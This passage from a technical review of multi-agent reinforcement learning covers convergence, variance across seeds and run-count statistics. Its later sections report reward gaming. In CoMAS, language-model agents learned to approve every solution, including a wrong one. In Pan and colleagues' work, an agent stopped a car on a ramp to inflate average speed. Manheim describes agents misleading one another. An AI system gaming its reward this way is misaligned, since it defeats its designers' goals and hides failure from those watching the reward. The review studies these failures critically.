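Rewards can also differ permanently between the agents of one run. In the hawk-dove game, two animals compete for a resource worth 2. A hawk takes all of it from a dove, two doves share it equally, and two hawks fight and get −1 each. If one player is always a hawk and the other always a dove, they receive 2 and 0. The hawk would get only 1 by becoming a dove, and the dove would get −1 by becoming a hawk, so neither has a reason to change. Their rewards stay the same from round to round, but the variance between the two agents remains 1.

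The same game has another equilibrium in which both players choose hawk half the time. Both then earn the same average reward, 0.5, but the variance of each agent's reward in a single round is 1.25. Two separate learners that follow replicator dynamics tend to leave this equilibrium, because as soon as one becomes slightly more aggressive, the other does better by giving way. Which of them becomes the hawk may depend on the seed. A given agent's reward can then differ greatly between runs even though the pair always earns 2 in total.

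Applied simulations often give agents different roles from the start, as the Brazilian oil simulation does, so the agents' returns may differ even after they finish learning. Unequal returns are evidence of unfinished learning only if there is reason to expect the agents to earn the same once they finish.

### Cycles and chaos in larger games

In a continuous model of a game with two players and two actions each, two numbers describe the policies, and a smooth path in two dimensions cannot be chaotic. Rock-paper-scissors needs four numbers, which allows more complicated paths. Sato, Akiyama and Farmer studied this case in 2002. They found, as *The Nash Equilibrium Revisited* (2007) recounts, that a zero-sum version has a conserved quantity, as planetary motion does, and that regular and chaotic paths lie finely interwoven. Nobody can tell in advance which kind of path an arbitrary starting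 point will lead to. *Stability and Diversity in Collective Adaptation* also reports several kinds of chaos for two agents adapting in this game. *Towards a taxonomy of learning dynamics in 2 x 2 games* (2017) finds that when agents learn in discrete steps, unstable learning may be chaotic even with two actions each.

To find out how common such behaviour is, Galla and Farmer (2011), in *Complex dynamics in learning complicated games*, generated two-player games at random, with 50 possible moves for each player. Their players give every move i a score Q_i and update it by

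Q_i(t + 1) = (1 − α)Q_i(t) + the expected payoff of move i

They then choose each move with probability proportional to exp(βQ_i). The parameter α sets how quickly they forget, and β sets how strongly they favour moves with high scores.

Policies tended to settle when the game was close to zero-sum and the players' memories were short, and to cycle or become chaotic when payoffs were unrelated and memories were long. In the most complicated cases, a move could be almost certain at one time and have a probability as low as 10⁻⁷² at another. Some runs followed a complicated path for a long time and then suddenly settled.

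In this model, the variance of rewards does contain information about convergence, because the model uses expected payoffs and the players' total payoff can change only if their policies do. When the learning was chaotic, Galla and Farmer found bursts of large changes in this total, separated by quiet periods. A burst would show that the players had not settled, but a researcher who stopped during a quiet period could easily conclude the opposite. In a strictly zero-sum game, the total is always zero, so it can't show whether the players have settled.

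Sanders, Farmer and Galla (2018) extended the analysis to more players in *The prevalence of chaotic dynamics in games with many players*. They found that the range of settings in which players reliably reach a single resting point shrinks to nothing as the number of players grows. In their examples with three players and 20 actions each, the outcome depended strongly on memory. When payoffs were moderately opposed, policies settled at α = 0.1, cycled at 0.038 and were chaotic at 0.037 and below. When players had common interests and long memories, there were many resting points, and the starting policies determined which one they reached, much as in the stag hunt.

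These results concern typical random games, but practical tasks are not random. Designers often give agents a shared reward or a clear division of labour, which may make learning much easier. Sanders and colleagues therefore give good reason not to assume that a large system will converge, but they do not estimate how often real systems fail to.

### When Q-learning settles

Forgetting has a stabilising effect because it pulls policies back towards even odds. Exploration does the same in Q-learning, a common algorithm in which an agent estimates the value of each action and usually, but not always, picks one with a high estimate. Hussain, Belardinelli and Piliouras (2023), in *Asymptotic Convergence and Performance of Multi-Agent Q-learning Dynamics*, study a continuous version:

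(dx_i/dt)/x_i = (r_i − average r) − T(ln x_i − average ln x)

where x_i is the probability of action i, r_i is its expected reward, and each average weights the actions by their probabilities. The first bracket is replicator dynamics. The second makes rare actions more common, with a strength set by the exploration rate T. Apart from the scaling of payoffs, this is the continuous form of the rule that Galla, Farmer and Sanders used, with T equal to α/β.

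In matching pennies, any positive T breaks the closed loops. The product (1 − x²)(1 − y²), which was constant without exploration, now changes according to

d/dt ln[(1 − x²)(1 − y²)] = T[x ln(p/(1 − p)) + y ln(q/(1 − q))]

Each term on the right is positive unless its player is already choosing evenly, so the product rises until it reaches 1 and both players are at equilibrium. Close to equilibrium, each loop shrinks the distance by a factor of exp(−2πT). With T = 0.1 the distance almost halves each loop, but with T = 0.01 it falls by only 6 per cent, so a system that is certain to converge may appear to cycle. Once it converges, the variance of the reward in a single round is 1, its maximum.

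Hussain and colleagues prove that the same holds for a broad class called weighted monotone games, which includes networks of zero-sum games and some cooperative ones: any positive exploration rate leads to a unique resting point. For all other games they give a sufficient condition. Q-learning converges to a unique resting point if every agent's exploration rate satisfies

T > δ(N − 1)

where N is the number of agents and δ is the most that one agent's change of action can alter the reward another agent gets for a given action.

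The resting point is a quantal response equilibrium, in which players choose better actions more often but still sometimes choose worse ones. It approaches an ordinary equilibrium only as exploration approaches zero. A theorem by Hart and Mas-Colell, which Garrido-Merchán discusses, shows that no fixed, smooth learning rule can reach ordinary equilibrium in every game if each player knows only its own payoffs. The guarantee can still cover every game because the resting point is a quantal response equilibrium rather than an ordinary one.

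The condition can require a lot of exploration. With ten agents and δ = 1, T must exceed 9. An agent choosing between two actions whose rewards differ by 1 would then pick the better one only about 53 per cent of the time. Such agents would have converged in a strict sense, but their behaviour would be hard to distinguish from that of the random bidders in the reinsurance study.

In the stag hunt, δ = 3, so the condition is T > 3. Just above that value, every run ends with each hunter choosing stag about 44 per cent of the time and earning about 2.70 on average, less than at either of the original equilibria. Exploration removes the variance between runs, but the hunters randomise permanently, so the variance within each run is about 1.1. The condition is stricter than necessary in this game, because T = 0.75 is enough for a unique outcome. But at that rate the hunters choose stag only 9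 per cent of the time and earn about 2.84.

Hussain and colleagues find a similar trade-off in experiments. In 35 randomly generated games, the agents' total reward generally fell as exploration increased and their policies became more stable. They also prove that, under certain conditions, agents that never settle earn at least as much total reward over the long run as they would at equilibrium, though an individual agent may earn less. Convergence therefore does not always bring higher rewards, although designers may still want it to make the system predictable.

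Not every kind of experimentation stabilises learning. Chakraborty, Agarwal and Chakraborty (2023), in *Replicator-mutator dynamics of Rock-Paper-Scissors game*, add mistakes to several learning rules. Some patterns of mistakes can make play cycle or become chaotic, while others can bring it to equilibrium in a game that would otherwise have been chaotic.

Policies that never settle may still show a regular pattern over the long run. D'Andrea and Light (2026), in *Equilibrium in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, argue that researchers should not generally expect standard decentralised algorithms to reach a stationary equilibrium in games with changing states. They prove that two such algorithms nonetheless approach a weaker condition. Under this condition, on average over the states visited and the policies in use at the time, no agent could have gained by always choosing some other fixed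 action in a given state, if everyone then continued with the policies of the moment. Agents can meet this condition while their policies keep changing.

### From small games to neural networks

These theorems rest on assumptions that deep reinforcement learning usually violates. The continuous equations assume very small steps, and larger steps can reverse the conclusion. *Heterogeneity, reinforcement learning, and chaos in population games* gives an example with two equally large groups, one learning three times as fast as the other. The system converges when the overall learning rate is low, but becomes unstable or chaotic as the rate increases.

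The equations also assume that each agent has access to the expected reward of every action. A deep learner usually observes only a single outcome of the action it took, which also depends on what the other agents happened to do. Garrido-Merchán notes that the continuous equation for Q-learning is exact for a version that updates all action values together, but only approximate for the ordinary version, which updates one at a time. Finite samples add noise to both the rewards and the updates. This noise can move policies from one loop to another in matching pennies, or from one outcome to the other in the stag hunt, and it prevents them from settling completely unless the update steps shrink.

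Many algorithms store past experience in a replay buffer and learn from it repeatedly. In a multi-agent system, that experience may come from policies the other agents no longer use. According to Garrido-Merchán, a centralised critic does not solve this problem, because the joint policy it evaluates is still changing.

The theory also treats the probability of each action as a separate quantity, but a neural network uses the same weights in many situations, so an update that improves behaviour in one can change it in another. Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, points out that algorithms that go beyond tables of separate values have no global convergence guarantees and can settle on poor policies without any diagnostic sign. The guarantee of Hussain and colleagues also assumes that exploration rates stay constant, but they usually fall during training.

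The positive results therefore transfer least well to deep learners. Nobody can calculate δ(N − 1) for a team of deep learners, set the exploration rate above it and be sure that training will converge. The counterexamples transfer better because each needs only one case. A network can learn to play both actions in matching pennies with equal probability, and its rewards at equilibrium will have a variance of 1 however it was trained. Likewise, two teams of networks can each converge in a stag hunt and earn different rewards.

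Cycling is less certain to carry over to deep learning. Extragradient and ordinary gradient steps behave differently in the same game, so Garrido-Merchán is only partly right to argue that the failures of simple learning rules transfer because they are properties of the game, not of the network. A deep learner in a game like matching pennies might circle, spiral outwards or settle, depending on its algorithm and settings, and finding out which requires measuring the policies themselves.

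## Repeated-run experiments: other causes of variance, and how many runs are enough

Researchers can also find out why rewards differ by training the same system many times. If they fix everything except one source of chance, any remaining spread must come from that source. Most of these experiments use a single learning agent, but multi-agent systems have all the same sources of chance and others.

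### Seeds, networks and code

Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, trained a simulated running robot ten times with the same algorithm and settings, changing only the random seed. They averaged the runs in two groups of five. The two average learning curves looked as if they came from different algorithms, and the difference was statistically significant (t = −9.09, p = 0.0016). There are 126 ways to split ten runs into two groups of five, so a split with a large difference may not be hard to find. The experiment shows that five runs can mislead, but it doesn't measure how often they do. According to *How Many Random Seeds?* (2018), every deep reinforcement learning paper that Henderson and colleagues reviewed used five seeds or fewer.

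Other choices, such as network size, made an even bigger difference. With the algorithm PPO, a network with two layers of 64 units earned an average of 2,201 on the running task, while one with layers of 400 and 300 units earned −1,180. Henderson and colleagues also found that each update changed the larger network's policy much more, with an update divergence 33.5 times as high on average. An unsuitable setting was the likely cause of the poor result, so more training with it might not have helped, even though the policies may have been unsettled, as the usual inference would suggest.

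Three published versions of another algorithm, TRPO, earned rewards of 1,939, 834 and 205 on this task with the same nominal settings. The code differs as well as the seed, so these gaps are not strictly across-run variance, but they look like it to anyone who compares results from different papers. *What Matters In On-Policy Reinforcement Learning?* (2020) later tested such implementation choices in more than 250,000 experiments. Performance depended surprisingly heavily on the probabilities that an agent gives to its actions before training.

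### One source of chance at a time

A seed usually controls several sources of randomness at once. In *Deterministic Implementations for Reproducibility in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Nagarajan, Warnell and Stone (2018) separated them by writing a version of deep Q-learning that gave identical results every time it ran on the same machine, then letting one source vary at a time. For each source, they trained five agents on the Atari game Breakout for 20 million steps.

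| What varied between runs | Average final score | Standard deviation | As a share of the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 146.7 | 0 | 0% |
| Choice of past experience to learn from | 132.8 | 8.9 | 7% |
| Rounding on the graphics processor | 126.5 | 15.7 | 12% |
| Exploratory actions | 126.9 | 21.4 | 17% |
| Random events in the game | 29.0 | 10.9 | 38% |
| Initial weights of the network | 108.6 | 47.4 | 44% |

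Even rounding errors produced a spread of 12 per cent. These errors are tiny at first, but eventually one changes an agent's action, which changes the agent's experience and everything it learns afterwards. With several learners, one agent's changed action also alters what the others experience, so small differences have more ways to grow.

In every group with some source of randomness, the runs started out similar, and the spread between them grew as training went on. Researchers who treat a shrinking spread as a sign of convergence would expect the opposite.

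The group in which nothing varied is also a problem for the inference. Its five runs shared every random choice, so the variance across them was exactly zero even though the agent was unsettled. Its learning curve was less stable than those of the other groups, and its score from a single starting position changed sharply between evaluations.

The ranking of the sources is much less certain than these two points. Nagarajan and colleagues could distinguish the effect of initial weights from the effect of rounding only at the 10 per cent significance level, and could not distinguish the effects of initial weights and exploration. When they used each run's best score instead of its final score, the choice of past experience went from producing the smallest standard deviation to producing the largest, because of one unusually good run.

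### Paired seeds in a simulated economy

In *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?*, Sharma (2025) studied variance across runs of a simulated economy in which a government learns how to set taxes while 100 households learn how much to work, save and spend. Sharma compared economies with and without a universal basic income, a payment that every household receives.

The usual method trains the two versions with unrelated seeds and compares their averages. Sharma instead trained both versions with each seed and averaged the differences. Suppose that there are n runs of each version, that σ₁ and σ₀ are their standard deviations across seeds, and that ρ is the correlation between their results when they share a seed. The variance of the estimated difference is then

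independent seeds: (σ₁² + σ₀²)/n

paired seeds: (σ₁² + σ₀² − 2ρσ₁σ₀)/n

If both versions' results have equal variance, pairing their runs multiplies the variance of the estimated difference between them by 1 − ρ, where ρ is the correlation between paired results. When ρ is 0.9, pairing cuts the variance to a tenth, which would take ten times as many runs without pairing.

Over 22 seeds, the correlations ranged from 0.68 to 0.99. When the government aimed for both high output and low inequality, the basic income reduced the Gini coefficient of wealth, a measure of inequality, by an estimated 0.039. The 95 per cent confidence interval from paired seeds was a reduction of 0.027 to 0.052. Treating the same 44 runs as unrelated gave an interval from a reduction of 0.097 to an increase of 0.018, so the direction of the effect was uncertain. Matching the paired precision with unrelated seeds would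 take more than 900 runs.

The high correlations also suggest where the variance comes from. Sharma proposes that training leads to one of a few distinct fiscal regimes, that the seed largely determines which one, and that a basic income only adjusts policy within it. This fits the finding that the typical difference in output between the two versions with the same seed was less than 15 per cent of the variation across seeds. If Sharma is right, much of the variance across runs comes from equilibrium selection, as in the stag hunt, and would remain after every run had settled.

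The evidence fits that explanation but doesn't prove it. An unlucky seed might instead slow down learning in both versions, which would also make their results rise and fall together. Training the low-scoring runs for longer would help distinguish slow learning from a different regime, because only slow learners should catch up.

Pairing may work less well elsewhere, because it needs the same seed to affect both versions similarly, and the Breakout experiments show that a small change can quickly make two runs behave differently. If the correlation is negative, pairing increases the variance. If it is zero, pairing leaves the variance unchanged, but five pairs provide only five differences from which to estimate the noise. The confidence interval is therefore about 20 per cent wider than it would be for two separate groups of five, so Sharma's claim that nothing is lost is not quite right.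 Even when pairing makes a comparison more precise, it does not reduce the across-run variance of either version or show whether either has converged.

### Noise from the evaluation

Scores can vary even when the policy is frozen. *What a CAGE 4 Score Measures* (2026), an audit of a benchmark for agents trained to defend computer networks, found that the benchmark's evaluation fixes the environment's seed but not the seed the agents use to choose actions. Two runs of the same two-episode evaluation, with the same environment seeds and no training in between, gave scores of −196.5 and −181.

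How a policy picked its actions mattered far more. One trained defender scored −187 when it sampled actions from its learned probabilities, but −552, with a standard deviation of 344, when it always took the most probable action. Both scores came from the same frozen policy, but a reader who saw only the standard deviation might suspect unfinished training.

Training adds further differences. When another group retrained this defender from the official code, it scored −202.34, compared with −193.68 for the original. *What a CAGE 4 Score Measures* points out that repeated evaluations of the original can differ by this much, so the lower score alone doesn't show whether the retrained defender is worse.

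The share of the spread that comes from evaluation depends on the system. *OpenThoughts-Agent* (2026) compares three nearly identical training runs of a language-model agent. Their scores on individual test sets of 50 to 127 tasks vary by 2.7 to 5.3 percentage points, and the paper attributes most of this to evaluation. That is plausible, since the score of an agent that solves a quarter of all tasks has a standard deviation of 4.3 points across random samples of 100 tasks.

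*Teach it to stop, not just to click* (2026) reaches the opposite conclusion for a different agent. It uses eight training seeds on each of three independent batches of data, then evaluates each trained agent again. Repeating the evaluation did not change the results, and the training seed explained at most 10 per cent of the variance. The rest came from the choice of data and from unexplained differences between runs. This analysis would be harder for agents that collect their own data as they learn, because changing the seed also changes the data.

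### Random rewards and miscoordination

Several agents can also produce variance by failing to coordinate. Palmer, Savani and Tuyls (2019), in *Negative Update Intervals in Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, explain why a learner may be unable to distinguish this from bad luck. They use the Climb Game, in which two agents each choose A, B or C and both receive the same reward:

| | Agent 2 chooses A | Agent 2 chooses B | Agent 2 chooses C |
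|---|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 chooses A** | 11 | −30 | 0 |
| **Agent 1 chooses B** | −30 | 7 | 6 |
| **Agent 1 chooses C** | 0 | 0 | 5 |

In a second version, the reward when both choose B is 14 or 0 with equal probability, so it still averages 7. An independent learner sees its own action and reward but not its partner's action. If agent 2 chooses B and receives 0, its partner may have chosen B too, with an unlucky draw, or may have chosen C.

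The more likely explanation for a zero depends on agent 1's policy. If agent 1 chooses B nine times in ten and C otherwise, miscoordination accounts for 18 per cent of the zeros. If it chooses B and C equally often, miscoordination accounts for two-thirds of them. If it always chooses B, none of the zeros come from miscoordination. Both policies are then fixed and in equilibrium, but the variance of the rewards stays at 49.

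Reward variance alone cannot show whether the agents have converged. In another game, coordination always gives a reward of 14, miscoordination always gives 0, and the partner coordinates half the time. The rewards have the same mean and variance as in the settled case. A researcher with a record of both agents' actions could tell the two games apart, but neither agent could do so from its own rewards.

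Learners that guess wrong end up with worse policies. One that judges each action by its average reward will avoid A, because it loses 30 whenever the partner chooses B. Two such learners move to C and may later switch to B, but they don't reach A. A learner that judges each action by its highest reward finds A in the first version, but in the second it prefers B, whose highest reward is 14 compared with 11 for A. Palmer and colleagues tested two compromises that give less weight to rewards that are lower than expected. Neither distinguishes low rewards caused by chance from those caused by the partner, and both often failed in a harder version of the game where two firefighters choose equipment without seeing each other.

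Randomness in the environment can also unsettle the agents' policies. When Palmer and colleagues added ten civilians who wander about and block the firefighters' paths, the estimated values of the pieces of equipment began to fluctuate, and the agents went through long periods of miscoordination. Palmer and colleagues illustrate this with individual runs, so it is unclear how common it is. Still, researchers can't always treat variance from the environment and variance from unsettled policies as separate quantities and add them up.

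A small spread can also be misleading in the deterministic Climb Game. *Benchmarking Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Cooperative Tasks* (Papoudakis, Christianos and colleagues, 2021) reports results for nine algorithms trained on this game with five seeds each. An episode lasts 25 rounds, so agents that always earn 11, 7 or 5 have returns of 275, 175 or 125. Four algorithms average 175 with a spread of 0.00, so every one of their runs reached the outcome worth 7 instead of the one worth 11. Independent Q-learning has the largest spread, 67.82, and the highest average, 195.

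Five runs would give exactly those two figures if two earned 275, one earned 175 and two earned 125. If so, the spread comes entirely from which outcome each run reached, and the least consistent algorithm was the only one to find the best outcome more than once. This also implies that 67.82 is a standard deviation, although the paper labels it a 95 per cent confidence interval. A proper interval for the average would be about ±94, far too wide to show that independent Q-learning is better than the other algorithms.

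### How precisely a spread can be known

A standard deviation from a few runs is itself only an estimate. If results follow a normal distribution, the true standard deviation σ lies, with 95 per cent confidence, between

s√((n − 1)/χ²_high) and s√((n − 1)/χ²_low)

where s is the measured standard deviation, n is the number of runs, and χ²_low and χ²_high are the points that cut off the lowest and highest 2.5 per cent of a chi-squared distribution with n − 1 degrees of freedom. The last column of the table shows how many times larger one measured standard deviation must be than another before a standard test at the 5 per cent level would detect a difference, if both come from the same number of runs.

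| Runs | True standard deviation, as a multiple of the measured one | Ratio needed to detect a difference |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.45 to 32 | 25 |
| 3 | 0.52 to 6.3 | 6.2 |
| 5 | 0.60 to 2.9 | 3.1 |
| 6 | 0.62 to 2.45 | 2.7 |
| 10 | 0.69 to 1.83 | 2.0 |
| 20 | 0.76 to 1.46 | 1.6 |
| 50 | 0.84 to 1.25 | 1.3 |

With five runs per method, one method can look twice as variable as another when there is no real difference. Two runs reveal almost nothing about the spread except that it is not much smaller than measured. Small samples underestimate the spread more often than they overestimate it, and the true value could be much further above the estimate than below it.

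*CRAX* (2026), a benchmark for agents that must learn within safety limits, includes 20 runs in each of eight environments. With three runs, the confidence intervals of the competing methods overlap for most of training, and the methods' ranking is unclear. On average, the intervals are about a quarter as wide with five runs as with two, but they narrow slowly after that. With ten runs, they are about six times as wide on the hardest tasks as on the easiest.

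This uncertainty is a problem for anyone who changes the reward and looks for an improvement. *Why2Speak* (2026) trains an agent three times with each of two reward objectives and measures how strongly its behaviour depends on its reasoning. The scores are 0.046, −0.070 and 0.110 for one objective and 0.080, 0.110 and 0.063 for the other. The averages differ by 0.056, less than a third of the range within the first objective. With only one run per objective, either objective could have scored higher.

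### When a few runs fail

The intervals in the table depend on the normal distribution, which describes results that cluster around one average, but training results often don't cluster this way. In *Teach it to stop, not just to click*, about 40 per cent of runs in the hardest setting scored near 0.09 and the other 60 per cent near 0.80, so hardly any scored near the average, which was a little above 0.5.

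*RLDISCOVER* (2026), which uses a language model to invent learning algorithms, has a starker example. In MountainCar, an underpowered car must build up enough momentum to climb a hill. A run either solves the task, with a score near −130, or fails with exactly −200. One of the invented algorithms solved it in eight runs out of ten, for an average of −144.9. An earlier test with three seeds averaged −178.6 because two of the runs failed. If the failure rate is one in five, at least two of three runs will fail about one time in ten.

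The opposite error is more common. At the same failure rate, three runs include no failures 51 per cent of the time. The measured standard deviation is then close to zero, although the true one is about 28, and multiplying it by 6.3 still leaves it too low. An interval that should contain the true value 95 per cent of the time therefore misses it more than half the time. Even ten runs include no failures 11 per cent of the time. The climate-policy study's two-seed results could contain the same error.

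In the MountainCar comparison, the standard algorithm failed all ten times, so its standard deviation was zero, while the better algorithm's was about 29. *Beyond Success Rates* (2026) finds a milder form of this pattern in agents that learn from recorded data. For two of its four algorithms, the settings with higher success rates often varied more between seeds, although a third showed the reverse in two environments. Variance can rise with success partly because a setting that never succeeds has no variance, so its first successes must increase it.

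### The interquartile mean and the bootstrap

Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, recommend two tools for small numbers of runs. One is the interquartile mean, which averages the middle half of the scores, so a single very bad or very good run has little effect on it. It is also more precise than the median because it uses more of the data.

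The other tool, the bootstrap, estimates uncertainty without assuming a normal distribution. It draws a new sample of runs from the existing ones, allowing repeats, and recalculates the result. After thousands of samples, the middle 95 per cent of the results form a confidence interval. When there are several tasks, Agarwal and colleagues draw runs separately within each task, so every sample contains the same mixture of tasks.

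They tested these tools on 26 Atari games, with 100 runs for each of five algorithms. Researchers usually summarised results on this benchmark by the median score across games. Agarwal and colleagues found that the median needs 50 to 100 runs, more than the 20 or 30 that many believed were plenty. The interquartile mean gave much narrower intervals for the same number of runs, partly because it pools scores across games. Three runs of 26 games provide 78 scores, but a researcher who wants to know whether one multi-agent system has converged on one task would have only three.

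Both tools are also less useful when the aim is to detect failed runs. In the MountainCar example, the interquartile mean would be about −130, because both failed runs fall in the lowest quarter, which it discards. That describes a typical run fairly but hides the evidence that some runs haven't learned the task. If the original sample contains no failures, the bootstrap can't help, because its resamples won't contain any either. Agarwal and colleagues found that bootstrap intervals are too narrow with three runs. They also recommend plotting the whole distribution of scores, which keeps failed runs visible. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) also advises looking at the distribution before choosing a method. Its default is the bootstrap, but intervals that assume a normal distribution need less data when that assumption holds.

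### What multi-agent studies report

*Towards a Standardised Performance Evaluation Protocol for Cooperative MARL* (Gorsane, Mahjoub and colleagues, 2022) reviewed the evaluation methods in 75 papers on cooperative multi-agent learning published from 2016 to 2022. A third of the papers gave no proper measure of uncertainty. The number of training runs followed no clear standard and was usually low, and many papers did not report how often they evaluated the agents or over how many episodes.

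Results for QMIX, the most popular algorithm, varied widely between papers on the same battle scenarios from the video game StarCraft. Differences in game version and training length explained some of the gap, but papers that matched on these and every other reported detail still disagreed. Some of this remaining disagreement must come from unreported differences in code or evaluation, though a reader could easily mistake it for instability in QMIX.

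Results also depend on the choice of scenarios. Gorsane and colleagues reanalysed an earlier comparison that had used 14 scenarios and five runs of each algorithm. QMIX performed better than a simpler algorithm, VDN, over all 14. They also compared the two on six of the scenarios, two each from easy, medium and hard, which looked like a selection any paper might have used. On those six, the algorithms performed equally well, and VDN learned faster.

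To make results comparable, they propose a standard protocol:

- Train each algorithm ten times, for 2 million steps if it can reuse old experience and 20 million if it cannot.
- Evaluate the agents every 10,000 steps over 32 episodes, and report the return together with a measure specific to the task, such as the win rate.
- Take the best joint policy found during training and evaluate it over 320 episodes.
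- Combine tasks with the interquartile mean and bootstrap intervals, and publish the settings, code and raw results.

Ten runs and open data would be a clear improvement on what the 75 papers did, but Gorsane and colleagues designed the protocol to compare algorithms' performance, not to diagnose convergence. Agents that reach a good joint policy and then lose it get the same final score as agents that keep it. The regular evaluations would reveal the difference, but they are noisy. If a team wins half its games, its measured win rate over 32 episodes has a standard deviation of 8.8 percentage points even when its policies are fixed. Over 320 episodes, that falls to 2.8 points.

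### How many runs are enough

How many runs are enough depends on what they are for. Ten runs are often reasonable for estimating typical performance, and paired seeds may reduce the number needed to compare two versions. Henderson and colleagues suggest checking the number of runs by increasing the measured results by, say, 25 per cent, resampling them many times, and counting how often a test detects the increase. If it seldom does, there are too few runs. Five runs were enough by this check for the steadiest combinations of algorithm and task, but not for the unstable ones.

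Comparing two spreads takes more runs. If the results are roughly normal, twenty runs of each system are enough to detect that one standard deviation is 1.6 times the other. In the reinsurance study, the across-run spreads for trained agents and random bidders are much too close to rank with only five seeds each.

Rare failures take the most runs to rule out. If each run fails with probability f, the chance that n runs include at least one failure is 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ. A 95 per cent chance of seeing a failure takes 14 runs if one run in five fails, and 29 if one in ten does. Ten runs without a failure are compatible, at 95 per cent confidence, with a failure rate of up to 26 per cent.

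## Steady rewards from unintended or unfinished behaviour

Thirty successful runs in a row would make frequent failures unlikely only if those failures lower the reward. Agents that exploit a loophole can earn a high, steady reward in every run, as the climate-policy agents could by delaying the end of episodes. Agents that stop exploring before they find anything better can also have steady rewards. Researchers who study specification gaming check such rewards by measuring the intended outcome separately. In simulated markets, researchers can calculate what competing sellers and a monopolist would charge, and compare the agents' prices with both.

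### Failures that need several agents

*Multiparty Dynamics and Failure Modes for Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (Manheim, 2019) describes how agents can defeat their own goals because of what other agents do. Each agent has a goal but optimises a metric that serves as a proxy for it. Manheim illustrates these failures with small models and real-world examples rather than training experiments.

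In accidental steering, agents together push a system into a state that none of them anticipated. One of Manheim's models has M_i = x_i, where x_i is the variable that agent i controls, and

G_i = a + Σx_j if Σx_j ≤ T

G_i = a − Σx_j if Σx_j > T

where T is a threshold that no agent can see. Suppose that there are ten agents, a = 10 and T = 8. If every agent raises its x from 0.7 to 0.9, every metric improves by 0.2, but every goal falls from 17 to 1. Overfishing can work like this when each fleet sees only its own catch. If the agents trained on their metrics, their learning curves would rise smoothly through the collapse.

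Coordination failure occurs when agents with compatible goals get in each other's way. In Manheim's example, agents divide a resource in proportion to their bids. If four agents have 10 coins each, every agent gets a quarter of the resource whether they all bid 1 or all bid 5, but the higher bids leave each agent with 5 coins instead of 9 to make use of its share. Such an outcome can be stable, so the agents' rewards could be steady but needlessly low.

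The remaining types involve an opponent. In adversarial optimisation, the opponent steers its victim towards situations where the victim's metric tracks its goal poorly. In input spoofing and filtering, the opponent plants false evidence in the victim's training data, much as some traders post orders they intend to cancel, or hides true evidence. Both could arise between learning agents if one discovers that misleading another increases its own reward. In goal co-option, the opponent controls the computer system the victim relies on and alters its reward, data or output. This is mainly a computer security problem. A victim trained on a corrupted reward could still converge, but on the opponent's objective.

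### Agents that approve every answer

Xue, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *CoMAS*, report a failure of this general kind in a group of language-model agents that train one another. One agent proposes a solution to a problem in maths, coding or science, another criticises it, and another gives it a score τ from 1 to 3 in the light of the criticism. The rewards are

solution: (τ − 1)/2

criticism: (3 − τ)/2

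so the critic gains whatever the solver loses. To find out whether this conflict matters, Xue and colleagues removed the scoring step. Critics now judged each solution correct or incorrect, the solver's reward was the share of critics who supported it, and the critics earned rewards for agreeing with each other.

The average reward rose steadily from about 0.8 towards its maximum of 1.0 because the agents learned to approve every solution. In one example, the task was to calculate the voltage across a copper strip in a magnetic field. The solver answered 0.95 volts, and both critics judged this correct, although one had first reported a calculation error and then repeated the same calculation. The standard formula gives about 16 microvolts, so the answer was roughly 60,000 times too large.

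A check on reward variance would have made this look like success. A reward between 0 and 1 with mean m has a variance of at most m(1 − m), so the standard deviation can be as high as 0.4 when the mean is 0.8, but no higher than 0.1 when the mean is 0.99. As the agents got better at gaming the reward, its variance had to shrink.

Benchmark scores show what the agents had learned. Averaged over seven benchmarks and two ways of answering, agents trained without the scoring step scored 0.2 percentage points lower than untrained ones, practically no change. The full method raised the average by 1.8 points. This comparison may overstate the full method's advantage, because its scores come from four agents, whereas Xue and colleagues state that they used two for experiments of this kind. With two agents, the full method's gain was only 0.6 points.

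Another variant kept the scoring but removed the criticism. The reward fell during training because the agents scored more and more harshly. One gave the lowest score to a chemistry solution whose answer, 0.323 moles, was very close to the correct 0.325. Average benchmark performance fell by 0.7 points. Both variants failed, although the reward rose in one and fell in the other.

In Xue and colleagues' full method, a solution's reward and its criticism's reward always add up to 1, so their average is 0.5 even if the agents learn nothing. They take the reward staying near 0.5 as a sign of stable training, but comparing the rewards with answers checked by an independent program gives better evidence. Over 30 training steps, accuracy rose from 38.4 to 45.8 per cent. Among solutions rewarded as correct, the share that were correct rose from 39.5 to 50.1 per cent. Among correct solutions, the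 share rewarded as correct rose from 20.3 to 38.1 per cent by step 10 but then fell to 29.0.

### Higher reward, worse outcomes

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) compared the reward with the intended outcome more systematically. They trained agents on nine flawed proxy rewards in four settings (traffic, a pandemic, insulin treatment and an Atari game) and also measured the "true" reward that each proxy was supposed to represent. With larger neural networks, the true reward fell for five of the nine proxies, abruptly in four of those cases.

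One agent controlled some of the cars that had to merge onto a busy highway. The aim was to keep commutes short, but the proxy reward was the average speed of all cars. Agents with small networks learned to merge, which slowed the other traffic slightly. Agents with large networks stopped their cars on the ramp. Suppose there are 20 cars on the highway and one on the ramp, and all 21 average 20 metres per second if the ramp car merges. If it stops instead and the others travel at 22, the average speed rises to 440/21, or about 21. The proxy improves by about 5 per cent, although the stopped car never finishes its commute.

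Pan and colleagues found these abrupt shifts by comparing agents of different sizes. A researcher who trained only the large agent might see an ordinary learning curve that rises and levels off, with no sudden jump. The paper's experiments on training time are closer to what a researcher would see in practice. In the Atari game, the agent had to survive as long as possible while flying smoothly, but the proxy reward gave smooth flight too little weight. Both rewards rose at first, but with further training the proxy reward kept rising while the true reward fell. A researcher who sees both rewards rising early in training may therefore wrongly conclude that the proxy is adequate.

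The two rewards can remain correlated after gaming begins. Pan and colleagues compared them over 30 episodes per agent and usually found a strong positive correlation, including in agents that gamed the proxy. Among one agent's episodes, those with a higher proxy reward may also have better outcomes, even though a different agent gets a higher proxy reward and worse outcomes on average.

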